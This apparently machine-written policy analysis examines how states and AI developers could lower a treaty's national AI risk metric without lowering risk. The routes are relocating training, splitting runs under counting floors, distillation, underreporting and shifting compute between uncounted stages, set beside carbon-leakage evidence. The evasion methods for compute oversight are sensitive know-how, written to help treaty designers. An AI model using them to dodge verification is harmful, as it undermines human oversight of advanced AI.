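# Leakage and gaming of national AI risk metrics

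## What a national AI risk metric is and four ways to lower it without lowering risk

A national AI risk metric is an estimate of how much a state adds to global AI risk, which a treaty would use to set that state's duties. It covers cross-border risks from AI systems that escape human control or that help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks. A state whose companies train many of the most advanced systems would score high and take on heavier duties, such as inspections or limits on new training, while a state with no such companies would score near zero and have few duties. No treaty works this way yet, and anyone who drafts one will have to account for ways that states and companies can lower the metric without lowering the risk.

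Many AI treaties could work without a national risk metric. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which every party gives up building AI far beyond human ability, so nobody has to compare states. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding rules for every system above a certain level of computing and capability. Someone would have to measure each system, but nobody would add up a state's total. A treaty needs a figure for each state when duties differ between states. Drafters could instead list the states with heavier duties by name, as the 1992 climate convention does in its annexes, though a list goes out of date as companies and computing move.

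The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a China-based forum on internet policy, supports unequal duties. It recommends sharing responsibility according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", following the climate-law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". It doesn't give the weights or units needed to turn this recommendation into duties.

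Existing AI law offers little to build on, and none of the agreements or proposals described here assigns duties by a state's share of the risk. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding treaty on the subject, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) it does not distinguish between models by capability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its obligations as principles for parties to put into domestic law. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of the most advanced models, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The same week, the United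 States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During a training run, a computer uses data to adjust these numbers step by step until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for this kind of arithmetic. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power and cooling.

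Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car travels. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, carries out 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

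Regulators became interested in compute because it tracks what models can do. As compute rises, a model's prediction error falls fairly regularly, and lower error tends to bring more ability. Developers can also estimate a training run's compute before it starts. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and generally not as the only basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. A treaty that set a state's duties by its total compute would rely on compute more than they recommend.

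There is also no agreed way to count the computing used to train a model. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out test runs and later training. The European Union's AI Act also counts later training and the computing used to make synthetic training data.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another (usually stronger) model, complicates the count further. The second model can gain a good deal of the first one's ability with much less computing than the first needed.

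### An example with three states

Suppose a treaty has three members, A, B and C. All the numbers here are invented, and one unit is 10^26 operations. The treaty has a counting floor of 2 units, so it ignores smaller training runs. A state takes on heavier duties if its counted runs total more than the duty threshold of 10 units a year.

| State | Training runs in the year | Metric, in units | Heavier duties |
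|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three runs of 4 units | 12 | Yes |
| B | None | 0 | No |
| C | One run of 3 units | 3 | No |
| World | Four runs | 15 | |

At the start, everyone trains at home and reports honestly, so the three figures add up to the true world total of 15. State A is 2 units over the line. If one of its developers cancels a run, A's figure drops to 8 and the true world total drops to 11, which is the kind of response the treaty is meant to produce. But if A's figure drops to 8 while the true world total stays at 15, A has shed its heavier duties without making the world any safer.

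The floor of 2 units keeps the arithmetic simple but would be a poor rule today. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Each would count as less than one unit, so the example's treaty would cover none of them.

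### Leakage, gaming and false reports

Leakage is risky activity that moves to less regulated states because of rules that bind other states. The leakage rate is the rise in activity abroad that a policy causes, divided by the fall at home. Suppose the heavier duties lead a developer in A to drop a run of 4 units, and a rival in B sees an opening in the market and starts a run of 2. The leakage rate is 2 divided by 4, or 50%, and the world total falls from 15 to 13. Nobody in this example cheated or tried to lower a figure. Economists have long estimated the same ratio for carbon emissions.

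Gaming is lowering the measured figure without lowering the risk it stands for. A company that leaves a training run out of its report is gaming the metric, but the leakage rate is zero because nothing has moved abroad. Gaming and leakage can also coincide, as when a developer in country A trains its next model in country B so that the run no longer counts against A. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Leakage occurs mostly because a treaty doesn't bind every country, so its drafters can respond by bringing in more members or setting terms for trade with non-members. They have to address gaming by changing what they count or how they check it.

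Some gaming is legal. A company that trains abroad and openly reports doing so has not lied. Tax lawyers similarly distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which is not. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) discusses a related problem in a plan for AI companies to publish how they divide their computing between research that makes models more capable and everything else. The paper recommends reporting through channels that punish misreporting, such as financial disclosures, but warns that a company could still make its numbers misleading without explicit deception. Preventing that requires a better counting rule, because penalties for false statements would not apply.

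### The four routes

A developer can relocate training to another state, using its own data centre or a rented one. If the treaty charges each run to the state where the chips are located, the run no longer counts towards the home state's total. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* treats the decision as a comparison between the burden of a new rule and the cost of avoiding it. According to the paper, moving is hard for firms that depend on large physical assets and much easier for firms that deliver digital products over the internet. Training seems to fall in between, because a data centre is fixed in place but a developer can rent chips in a different one and transfer the finished model as a file. Governments can also encourage relocation, mainly in the states that receive the firms. A state with light rules shares in the gains when companies arrive, as Ireland did with technology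 firms, so it has a reason to keep its rules light. The paper adds that firms relocate less often than these incentives suggest, partly because governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad.

Splitting, also done by the developer, divides one large training effort into pieces that each fall under the counting floor. The pieces might run at different sites, belong to different companies on paper, or follow one another as separate stages. Whether this works depends on the aggregation rule, which determines which pieces of computing count as one run. Existing conventions disagree about whether later training stages count at all, so a developer could do some splitting openly by relying on a favourable reading of the rule. A government can make splitting easier by writing a narrow aggregation rule into its domestic law.

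In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a strong model that someone else built in another state. The developer's own training run is small, so its home state's figure barely rises, though the new model may be far more capable than a run of that size would suggest. The computing used to train the original model counts toward the other state's figure, or toward no state's if that state is outside the treaty. The home government only has to let this happen. Because the developer really has used fewer operations, any metric that adds up operations can be accurate and still understate the danger.

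A developer can underreport to its government, and a government can pass on a low figure to the treaty body, knowingly or not. Outsiders would struggle to tell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs today, and offers some of the company's own measurements as a partial remedy. Unlike lawful avoidance, underreporting makes the figure itself wrong, although an honest mistake can produce the same wrong figure.

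### When avoidance pays

Whether anyone takes these routes comes down to a comparison that economists also use for tax and crime. Avoidance pays when

V > C + p × F

where V is the value of lighter duties, C is the cost of the avoidance itself, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Take a state for which lighter duties are worth 100 (again an invented number). A false report costs it 5 to prepare, and the penalty is 300. If inspectors catch one false report in five, the expected cost is 5 + 60 = 65, and lying pays. If they catch two in five, the expected cost is 125 and it doesn't. The tipping point is a detection rate of just under a third.

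Lawful avoidance carries no penalty, so the last term disappears and the condition becomes V > C. Better inspection alone therefore does little to prevent it. Avoidance depends on how much it costs to rent chips abroad or reorganise a training run, and on whether the counting rules let either move lower the metric.

Inspection does matter for false reports, but the evidence on how well it works is discouraging. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for checking what states and companies claim about their AI work vary in maturity and need more research and testing. International proposals for controlling compute rely on tools such as meters built into chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. For now, the chance of detection, p, is probably low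 for anything well hidden, and nobody can estimate it well. A treaty could try to compensate with a larger penalty, F, but its members would have to be willing to impose it on a powerful state.

The condition also has to be worked out separately for the developer and the state. A developer wants lighter domestic rules, which it may get by moving abroad. Its government wants lighter treaty duties but would rather keep the jobs and tax revenue, so it may prefer reporting a low figure to leaving a data centre empty. The benefit to a state depends on how far it is from the threshold. State A escapes its heavier duties by shedding 2 units, but a state at 30 units would gain nothing from the same cut.

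### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers established the link between compute and capability by studying developers who had strong reasons to turn extra compute into better models and little reason to make their compute use look small. A treaty with a duty threshold would give developers that reason, and the link might no longer hold.

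Heim and Koessler are more optimistic. They count resistance to circumvention among the advantages of compute, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. Better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. Their argument is good, but it applies to a given model design and training method, and to the compute a model actually used. Relocation, splitting and underreporting don't change how much compute was used, only how much the treaty counts against a particular state, and distillation changes the training method. So a national compute total could be easy to game even if compute is quite hard to game as a measure of one model.

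Other measures have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before later training. A lower loss means a stronger base model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Under a limit on loss alone, a developer could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without changing the figure.

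## How carbon leakage is measured and how large it has been

Climate policy offers the longest record of leakage. Some countries have capped or priced their carbon emissions for about twenty years while others have not, and economists have tried to work out how much of the pollution moved. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, write the leakage rate as

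leakage rate = ΔE(outside) ÷ −ΔE(inside)

where ΔE is the change in emissions inside or outside the countries that adopt the policy, and the minus sign turns a cut at home into a positive number. Suppose a group of countries puts a price on carbon and cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes (Mt), and emissions in the rest of the world rise by 1.4 Mt because of it. The leakage rate is 1.4 ÷ 10, or 14%, and the world total falls by 8.6 Mt instead of 10. At 100% the policy would do nothing for the climate, and above 100% it would do harm, which can happen if factories abroad burn dirtier fuel. The rate can also be negative, when emissions abroad fall along with those at home.

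Economists measure both changes against what would have happened without the policy. If emissions abroad grew by 50 Mt and would have grown by 48.6 Mt anyway, only 1.4 Mt is leakage. Nobody can observe the 48.6 Mt, so economists have to estimate it, and a small error in that estimate can double the estimated leakage rate or reduce it to zero.

### How emissions move

The most familiar channel is lost business. A carbon price raises a steelmaker's costs, so its customers switch to a competitor in a country without one, or the steelmaker shifts output to its own plants abroad. *Analysis of the competitive situation and the carbon leakage risk* (Thie, Görlach and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency, distinguishes operational leakage, in which firms use existing plants abroad more heavily, from investment leakage, in which they build new plants abroad. Operational leakage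 depends on current carbon costs. Investors look many years ahead and also respond to rules they expect, so a policy can move investment before it raises any firm's costs.

Carbon leakage occurs through fuel prices even when no firm moves abroad. When a large group of countries burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. But a carbon price can also lower emissions abroad if it leads firms to develop cleaner methods that spread to other countries.

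Leakage can happen even inside one country, as Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) point out in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review in *Climate Policy*. Carbon markets often exempt small installations, and some of the modelling papers they review find that these exemptions push production towards unregulated firms that pollute more. The counting floor in an AI treaty is an exemption of the same kind.

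The harm from leakage also depends on the country that receives the emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for developing ones, so a developing country could take in a steel plant without affecting its own climate obligations. Under the Paris Agreement, almost every country has a target of some sort. Thie and colleagues explain that if the receiving country has a strict cap, it has to offset the extra emissions elsewhere in its economy, and the world total doesn't rise. If the cap is so loose that the country would never have reached it, the leaked emissions are a net addition.

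A treaty with a duty threshold creates loose caps of this kind. In the earlier three-state example, state B could take in two of A's 4-unit runs and still stay below the threshold. For leakage purposes, B is therefore much like a state outside the treaty, even though it is a member.

### What economic models predict

Most published leakage rates are forecasts. An economist runs a model of world trade with and without a carbon price and compares the emissions. The model therefore provides the counterfactual, which can't be observed in the real world. The usual tool is a computable general equilibrium model, which represents whole economies and lets prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. Partial equilibrium models treat a single industry, such as cement, in more detail. The main weakness of these forecasts is their assumptions, especially about how readily buyers replace domestic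 goods with foreign ones.

Branger and Quirion gathered 310 estimates of leakage from 25 such studies, dating from 2004 to 2012. Without any protection for home industry, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in making them, they ranged from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. After allowing for other differences between the scenarios, Branger and Quirion estimate that the border charge reduces leakage by 6 percentage points.

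The similar results of these studies are less independent than they seem. Fourteen of the 25 studies came from one special issue of a journal, and all but one of the general equilibrium models used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion also note that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their settings, which may make the published figures more similar.

Chen and colleagues found a much wider spread of leakage rates, from about −8% to 90%, across 25 modelling studies of carbon markets. The mean was 27%, but they warn readers not to apply it to any particular scheme. Each additional tenth of world emissions that a policy covers lowers the estimated rate by about 4.7 percentage points. The rate also depends on which countries join. One study in the review predicted 28% leakage through lost business if the EU acted alone, but 3% if China joined it. Measures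 against leakage, such as border charges and subsidies tied to output, lower the estimates by about 9 percentage points.

The choice of model affects estimated leakage rates more than anti-leakage measures do. Chen and colleagues find that general equilibrium models give rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models. They suggest that general equilibrium models capture economy-wide adjustments that dampen leakage, while many of the others cover only energy or one carbon-intensive industry. But earlier reviews, including Branger and Quirion's, found higher rates in general equilibrium models. Because reviewers disagree about whether these models raise or lower estimates, treaty designers have reason not to put much trust in any one forecast.

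### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

Because the Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for some countries and not others, economists could look for leakage in trade records. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) calculated the carbon emitted in making the goods that 40 countries traded with one another in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007. They included emissions from the whole supply chain, such as those from a power station that supplies an aluminium smelter. If Kyoto caused leakage, countries with targets should have imported more of this carbon from countries without them.

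A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because countries chose whether to accept targets. A country already moving out of heavy industry might have found it easy to sign and would have imported more steel in any case. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for everything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, and tested whether trade between two countries shifted when one had a target and the other didn't. They estimated that carbon imports from countries without targets were about 8% higher than they would otherwise have been, and that the carbon intensity of those imports was about 3% higher. Basic metals and paper showed some of the largest increases.

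The estimate depends on the method. Aichele and Felbermayr's 8% fell to 2% when they looked only at year-to-year changes, and to 3% when they dropped China and the former communist countries. China had joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, so the effect of its export boom is hard to separate from that of the protocol. Comparing averages over several years before and after ratification gave 10%. All of these estimates are positive, so it is fairly likely that some leakage occurred, but the amount remains uncertain.

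The 8% is a rise in imports, so it is also not comparable with the modellers' 14%. Calculating a leakage rate also requires the cut in domestic emissions, which this design could not estimate. To estimate that cut, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) used membership of the International Criminal Court as a variable that should predict whether a country took on a Kyoto target without itself affecting emissions. The paper estimates that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the carbon footprint, which counts the emissions behind everything a country's residents use, including imports.

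Taken at face value, this means that leakage cancelled the savings entirely. That is far more leakage than most forecasts predicted. The estimate uses data from only 40 countries, and it depends on the strong assumption that the countries that joined the court weren't also changing in other ways that affected their emissions or trade. If they were, the method would wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to Kyoto.

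### What happened under the EU emissions trading system

The EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) started in 2005. It caps total emissions from power stations and large factories, which need an allowance for every tonne they emit and can trade allowances with each other. This trading gives economists an actual carbon price to study, whereas for Kyoto they had only a record of which countries had signed.

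Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage. They used four measures of how strict the policy was, and examined both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them. However, their trade data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage within companies, using the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The EU system covered 261 of them. Companies that already have factories on several continents should find it easier than most to shift production, yet the regulated companies showed no sign of moving emissions out of Europe. The results rule out a leakage rate above 14% within these companies, a figure that matches the mean of the earlier forecasts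 only by coincidence. Their emissions outside Europe also fell, perhaps because they used cleaner technology at all their sites.

This is a careful study of one route for leakage. It would miss cases where a European steelmaker lost customers to a foreign rival, because the extra emissions would appear in the rival's accounts.

Studies covering more years have found more leakage. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022) analysed trade among 60 countries from 2000 to 2018 and estimated that the trading system made EU imports about 4% more carbon-intensive. *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU* (Böning, Di Nino and Folger, 2023), a European Central Bank working paper, concluded that rising emissions in the same industries elsewhere more than offset the cuts in the EU, which would put the leakage rate above 100%.

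That conclusion is hard to accept as a leakage rate, because the formula counts only the rise in foreign emissions that EU policy caused. Böning and colleagues treat the gap that opened after 2005 between EU industries and the same industries elsewhere as evidence of leakage. They allow for earlier trends, but China's heavy industry was expanding fast in those years for reasons that had little to do with European carbon prices.

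### Investment and electricity

Chen and colleagues also pooled studies of what happened after carbon markets opened, leaving out those with a medium or high risk of bias. The results below show where researchers have found a clear effect. They are not leakage rates, and effect sizes can't be compared across rows because the studies measured different things.

| What might have moved | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Clearly above zero? |
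|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | No |
| Electricity generation in neighbouring US states | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) | No |
| Emissions within the same firm or group | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) | Yes |

The electricity studies cover California and a group of north-eastern states whose carbon markets put a price on power-plant emissions. Power lines cross the state borders, so utilities can buy electricity from plants in neighbouring states that pay no carbon price. The average effect is uncertain because the studies' results differ so much, but coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose by a small, statistically significant amount. One modelling study in the review estimated the leakage rate of California's scheme at 45%.

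The clearest shifts were in investment, and some happened quickly. Firms in Chinese cities and provinces with pilot carbon markets invested more in places without one. Researchers could detect this within about three years, even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. In Europe the effect was strongest in trade-intensive sectors and in industries that could move easily or had little capital invested in plant.

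But firms that open foreign subsidiaries don't necessarily move much of their emissions abroad. Kuusi and Wang observe that in the German study included in the review, the few firms that shifted production abroad were not heavy emitters. Nicolas Koch, who co-wrote the German study, told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors. He thought this was plausible because high capital costs make relocation expensive.

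### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how leakage is measured. A rise in imported carbon, a shift within one company and a new subsidiary abroad are all signs of leakage, but a study can find one without the others. The forecasts also assume conditions that European factories hadn't yet faced. An EU allowance cost about €3 in 2013 and about €80 in January 2022, according to Kuusi and Wang, and most studies of the EU system use data from before that rise. The European Commission puts the average price for 2024 at €65. Manufacturers also received many of their allowances free, and the EU began phasing these out only in January 2026, according to the think tank Bruegel.

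A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take an invented steel plant that emits 4 Mt a year and would cost €3 billion to replace abroad:

- At €3 a tonne with no free allowances, moving saves €12 million a year, and the new plant takes 250 years to pay for itself.
- At €80 a tonne with no free allowances, moving saves €320 million a year, and the new plant pays for itself in a little over nine years.
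- At €80 a tonne with 90% of allowances free, the saving drops to €32 million a year, and payback takes about 94 years.

These calculations leave out wages, transport and interest, but they may help explain why so few plants moved. A steel plant also lasts for decades, so its owner may not face a real choice of location until the plant needs replacing. A study covering seven or eight years would miss most of those decisions.

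However, low prices and free allowances can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese pilots had very low prices, and investment moved anyway. Kuusi and Wang also describe a 2021 working paper by Ulmer that compared European sectors that only just qualified for free allowances with sectors that had to buy theirs. The free allowances seemed to make little difference to trade.

### What carries over to AI

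A training run is much easier to move than a steel plant. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 88 million chip-hours on older Nvidia chips. Suppose, using invented prices, that a chip costs $2 an hour at home and 10% more abroad. The computing then costs about $175 million at home, and moving it adds about $17.5 million, plus the trouble of transferring data and working with an unfamiliar data centre. The developer doesn't have to abandon its chips at home, since it can use them to run finished models for customers. It also chooses a location for each run, while a steelmaker may do so once in a generation.

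Under the earlier condition for lawful avoidance, V > C, heavy industry mostly stayed put because C was very large. For a developer that can rent chips, C may be so small that even modest duties exceed it. The firms that moved in the German study emitted little carbon, whereas the activity that a compute metric counts in AI is easy to move. The reassuring results on European manufacturing are therefore a poor guide to AI, and the studies of investment and electricity are a better one. A rented data centre resembles an unregulated power plant in a neighbouring jurisdiction, because the capacity already exists and the product arrives by wire.

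Several things limit how fast training could move. A large run needs thousands of chips with enough power and fast connections between them, which many states lack. Export controls may keep the best chips out of some countries, and a developer may not trust a foreign site to protect its model from theft. At first, leakage could be no larger than the suitable capacity already available abroad. After that it would depend on construction, and here Thie and colleagues' point about investors applies. If a treaty announced heavier duties five years ahead, companies could start building their data centres elsewhere immediately.

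Several mechanisms that affect carbon leakage have no close equivalent in AI. When countries that limit emissions buy less fuel, its price falls and other countries buy more. Training AI models doesn't use up a comparable fuel. Chips come closest, since weaker demand in the states bound by the rules could lower prices for everyone else, but chipmakers can respond by producing fewer. AI also has nothing like the switch from coal to gas that complicates the American electricity results. Shipping costs protect some heavy industry from foreign competition, but they hardly matter for a model, which can be sent as a file.

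Cleaner production methods reduce harm when they spread abroad, but the spread of more efficient AI training methods probably increases risk, because developers abroad can build a stronger model with the same computing, or an equally strong one with less. Total computing operations outside the treaty could fall while the risk there rose, in which case a leakage rate calculated from operations would be negative.

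Carbon also differs from computing in that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas the risk from a training run depends on what the developer builds and how carefully. In the earlier example, a run of 2 units in B replaced one of 4 in A, a leakage rate of 50%. If B's weaker safety rules doubled the risk per unit, the leakage rate measured in risk would be 100%, and the treaty would not have reduced risk.

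The duties also differ in form. A firm pays a carbon price on each chargeable tonne, so moving half its output saves about half its bill. A duty that applies in full above a threshold gives a state just over the line, like A, a strong incentive to get below it, but gives a state far above it almost none. We can learn little from carbon studies about how governments or companies would respond to such a threshold.

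For these reasons, neither the 14% from the older forecasts nor the 27% from the newer ones can serve as a forecast for AI. The finding on coverage is more useful because its logic doesn't depend on carbon. Activity has fewer places to go when the countries best able to host it are members. For AI, those are the states with large data centres and plenty of chips. They would also need to face duties on the activity they take in, since membership alone didn't stop B from receiving A's runs.

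Estimating an AI leakage rate would require AI data, which the treaty body would need to start collecting before the duties took effect. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had usable figures only from 2007, two years after the EU system began, so they could not make an ordinary before-and-after comparison. They could argue that they had missed little, because allowances were so cheap in those first years that firms had hardly any reason to move. If a treaty's duties applied in full from the first day, late data collection might miss developers who had already moved.

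## Choosing what to count

The three-state example counted training compute. A treaty could instead count the chips a state's companies hold, the money they spend developing AI, the pretraining loss of their models, or the models' scores on capability tests.

Compute, chips and money go into making models, so a treaty body can total each of them across a state. A loss or test score describes a single model, so adding scores across models makes no sense. A state with ten mediocre models isn't ten times as dangerous as a state with one, and it may be less dangerous than a state with one excellent model. A treaty that used loss or test scores would have to take each state's strongest model, or count the models past a set threshold.

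### Training compute

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the computing used to train a model, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that pretraining compute has become a weaker guide to capability because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The company's o1, which Epoch AI believes was GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 77% when allowed to reason at length. That extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so it would have raised a metric that counts total training operations by less than 10%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have brought almost no improvement.

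The easiest way to lower a compute figure is to shift work into stages that the rule leaves out. Most rules count only pretraining and later training. They leave out reward models, the separate models that score a developer's main model during reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of computing. Rules also differ on whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, according to Epoch AI. The EU's rule would count that computing, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, would not have. A developer near the threshold for being counted could get under it by moving work from one stage to another, with little effect on the finished model.

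Developers know how much compute they use, and a company that rents chips to them can estimate it. Outsiders have to guess, because AI companies usually keep the number secret, and their guesses are often far off, as Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 showed.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed figure

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took considerably fewer. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, replied there that he had assumed computing equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the Opus 4 models and now guesses about 25,000. He also points out that Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos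 and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks that relying on this threshold alone would miss some capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post.

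Both men attribute this mainly to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing a year later. If a model takes C operations today, then

operations needed after t years = C ÷ 6^t

Over two years, the compute needed to produce a given model falls by a factor of 36, so a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 2.8 × 10^24 then. A run of 10^26 operations two years from now would produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 today. At this rate, cutting a threshold tenfold, as Anthropic recommends, offsets only about 15 months of progress.

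The three-state treaty would do even worse. A year later, state A's developers could match each of their 4-unit runs with a run of about 0.67 units. Every run would then fall below the counting floor, and A's metric would drop from 12 to zero even though nobody had moved a run or filed a false report. In practice, developers would probably use much of the efficiency gain to train stronger models, and then A's figure might hardly change while the risk rose.

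Regular updates to the threshold are the obvious remedy, but thresholds are hard to set, and updates can't correct for differences in efficiency between developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data. If he is right, a state that hosts an efficient developer would look safer than a state whose developers get weaker models from the same number of operations. A treaty body could try to weight each developer's operations by its efficiency, but it would need to know the developer's algorithms, which developers guard at least as closely as their compute.

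The sixfold estimate is an average, and treaty drafters shouldn't write it in as a constant. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. Epoch AI adds that governments could manage by updating their thresholds if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but the training process keeps changing too.

### Chips held

A chip count measures how much computing a state's companies could do, however they use the chips. It includes capacity used for experiments, synthetic data and reward models as well as for the final training run, so a developer can't lower it by relabelling one stage as another. This is an advantage now that a single run reveals less about a developer. Kaplan no longer trusts the size of a training run as a guide to capability, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

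But companies use many chips to run finished models for customers, not to train new ones, so a state with a large cloud industry would score high even if nobody there developed advanced AI. Running models also carries some risk, because a thousand copies of a dangerous model do more harm than one, but the risk per chip is probably lower than in frontier research. Dean and Larsen's plan asks companies to report how they divide their computing, which would help separate the two uses but would bring back the relabelling problem.

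A crude count of chips is easy to lower, because a company can replace old chips with fewer, faster ones. The treaty would have to weight each chip by its speed, which depends on the number format, since chips do arithmetic faster when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips typically run about twice as fast in the 8-bit format, while the company's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. Measuring speed in 8 bits instead of 16 would therefore more than double a Rubin chip's weight relative to an older one, so states with many new chips would argue for 16 bits.

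Once the weights are settled, the easiest remaining way to lower the figure is for a developer to rent chips in another state. The developer loses no capability, and whether its home state benefits depends on who is held responsible for rented chips.

Chips are easier to observe than training runs, since the chipmaker has sales records and a large data centre needs a building and a lot of power. Small sites are harder to find, and they matter more as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years about 280 of Nvidia's A100 chips could produce in a year a model that takes 10,000 of them a year today. backslashN raises this concern about treaties that monitor only large clusters, because a developer could run newly published algorithms on chips that nobody monitors.

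### Money spent

Spending covers almost everything that goes into AI development, including researchers' salaries and data purchases, which neither compute nor chip counts capture. A spending metric would pick up a developer that improves its algorithms by hiring more scientists. But prices vary between countries, and a government can supply cheap electricity or land that never appears in a company's accounts. Spending is also only loosely related to risk. Spending on a data centre that serves customers is hard to distinguish from spending on one that trains frontier models, and a dollar buys more capability each year as algorithms improve.

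Companies can lower the recorded cost of a training run through the prices they charge within their own group. The run of 10^26 operations priced earlier cost about $175 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer rents the chips from a sister company abroad that charges $1, the recorded cost of the same run halves. Tax authorities have rules against this practice, but those rules depend on estimating a fair market price, which is hard for a cluster that no outsider could rent.

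Experienced observers already monitor spending. Auditors check company accounts, tax authorities can demand records, and stock markets require regular disclosures. Anthropic has recently listed its shares, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so investors will now see much more of its spending. Private companies and government laboratories disclose far less, and ordinary accounts don't show how much went into each model. Spending therefore seems more useful for checking other figures than as the metric itself.

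### Pretraining loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token that actually comes next, researchers take the probability the model gave it, and average the results as

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

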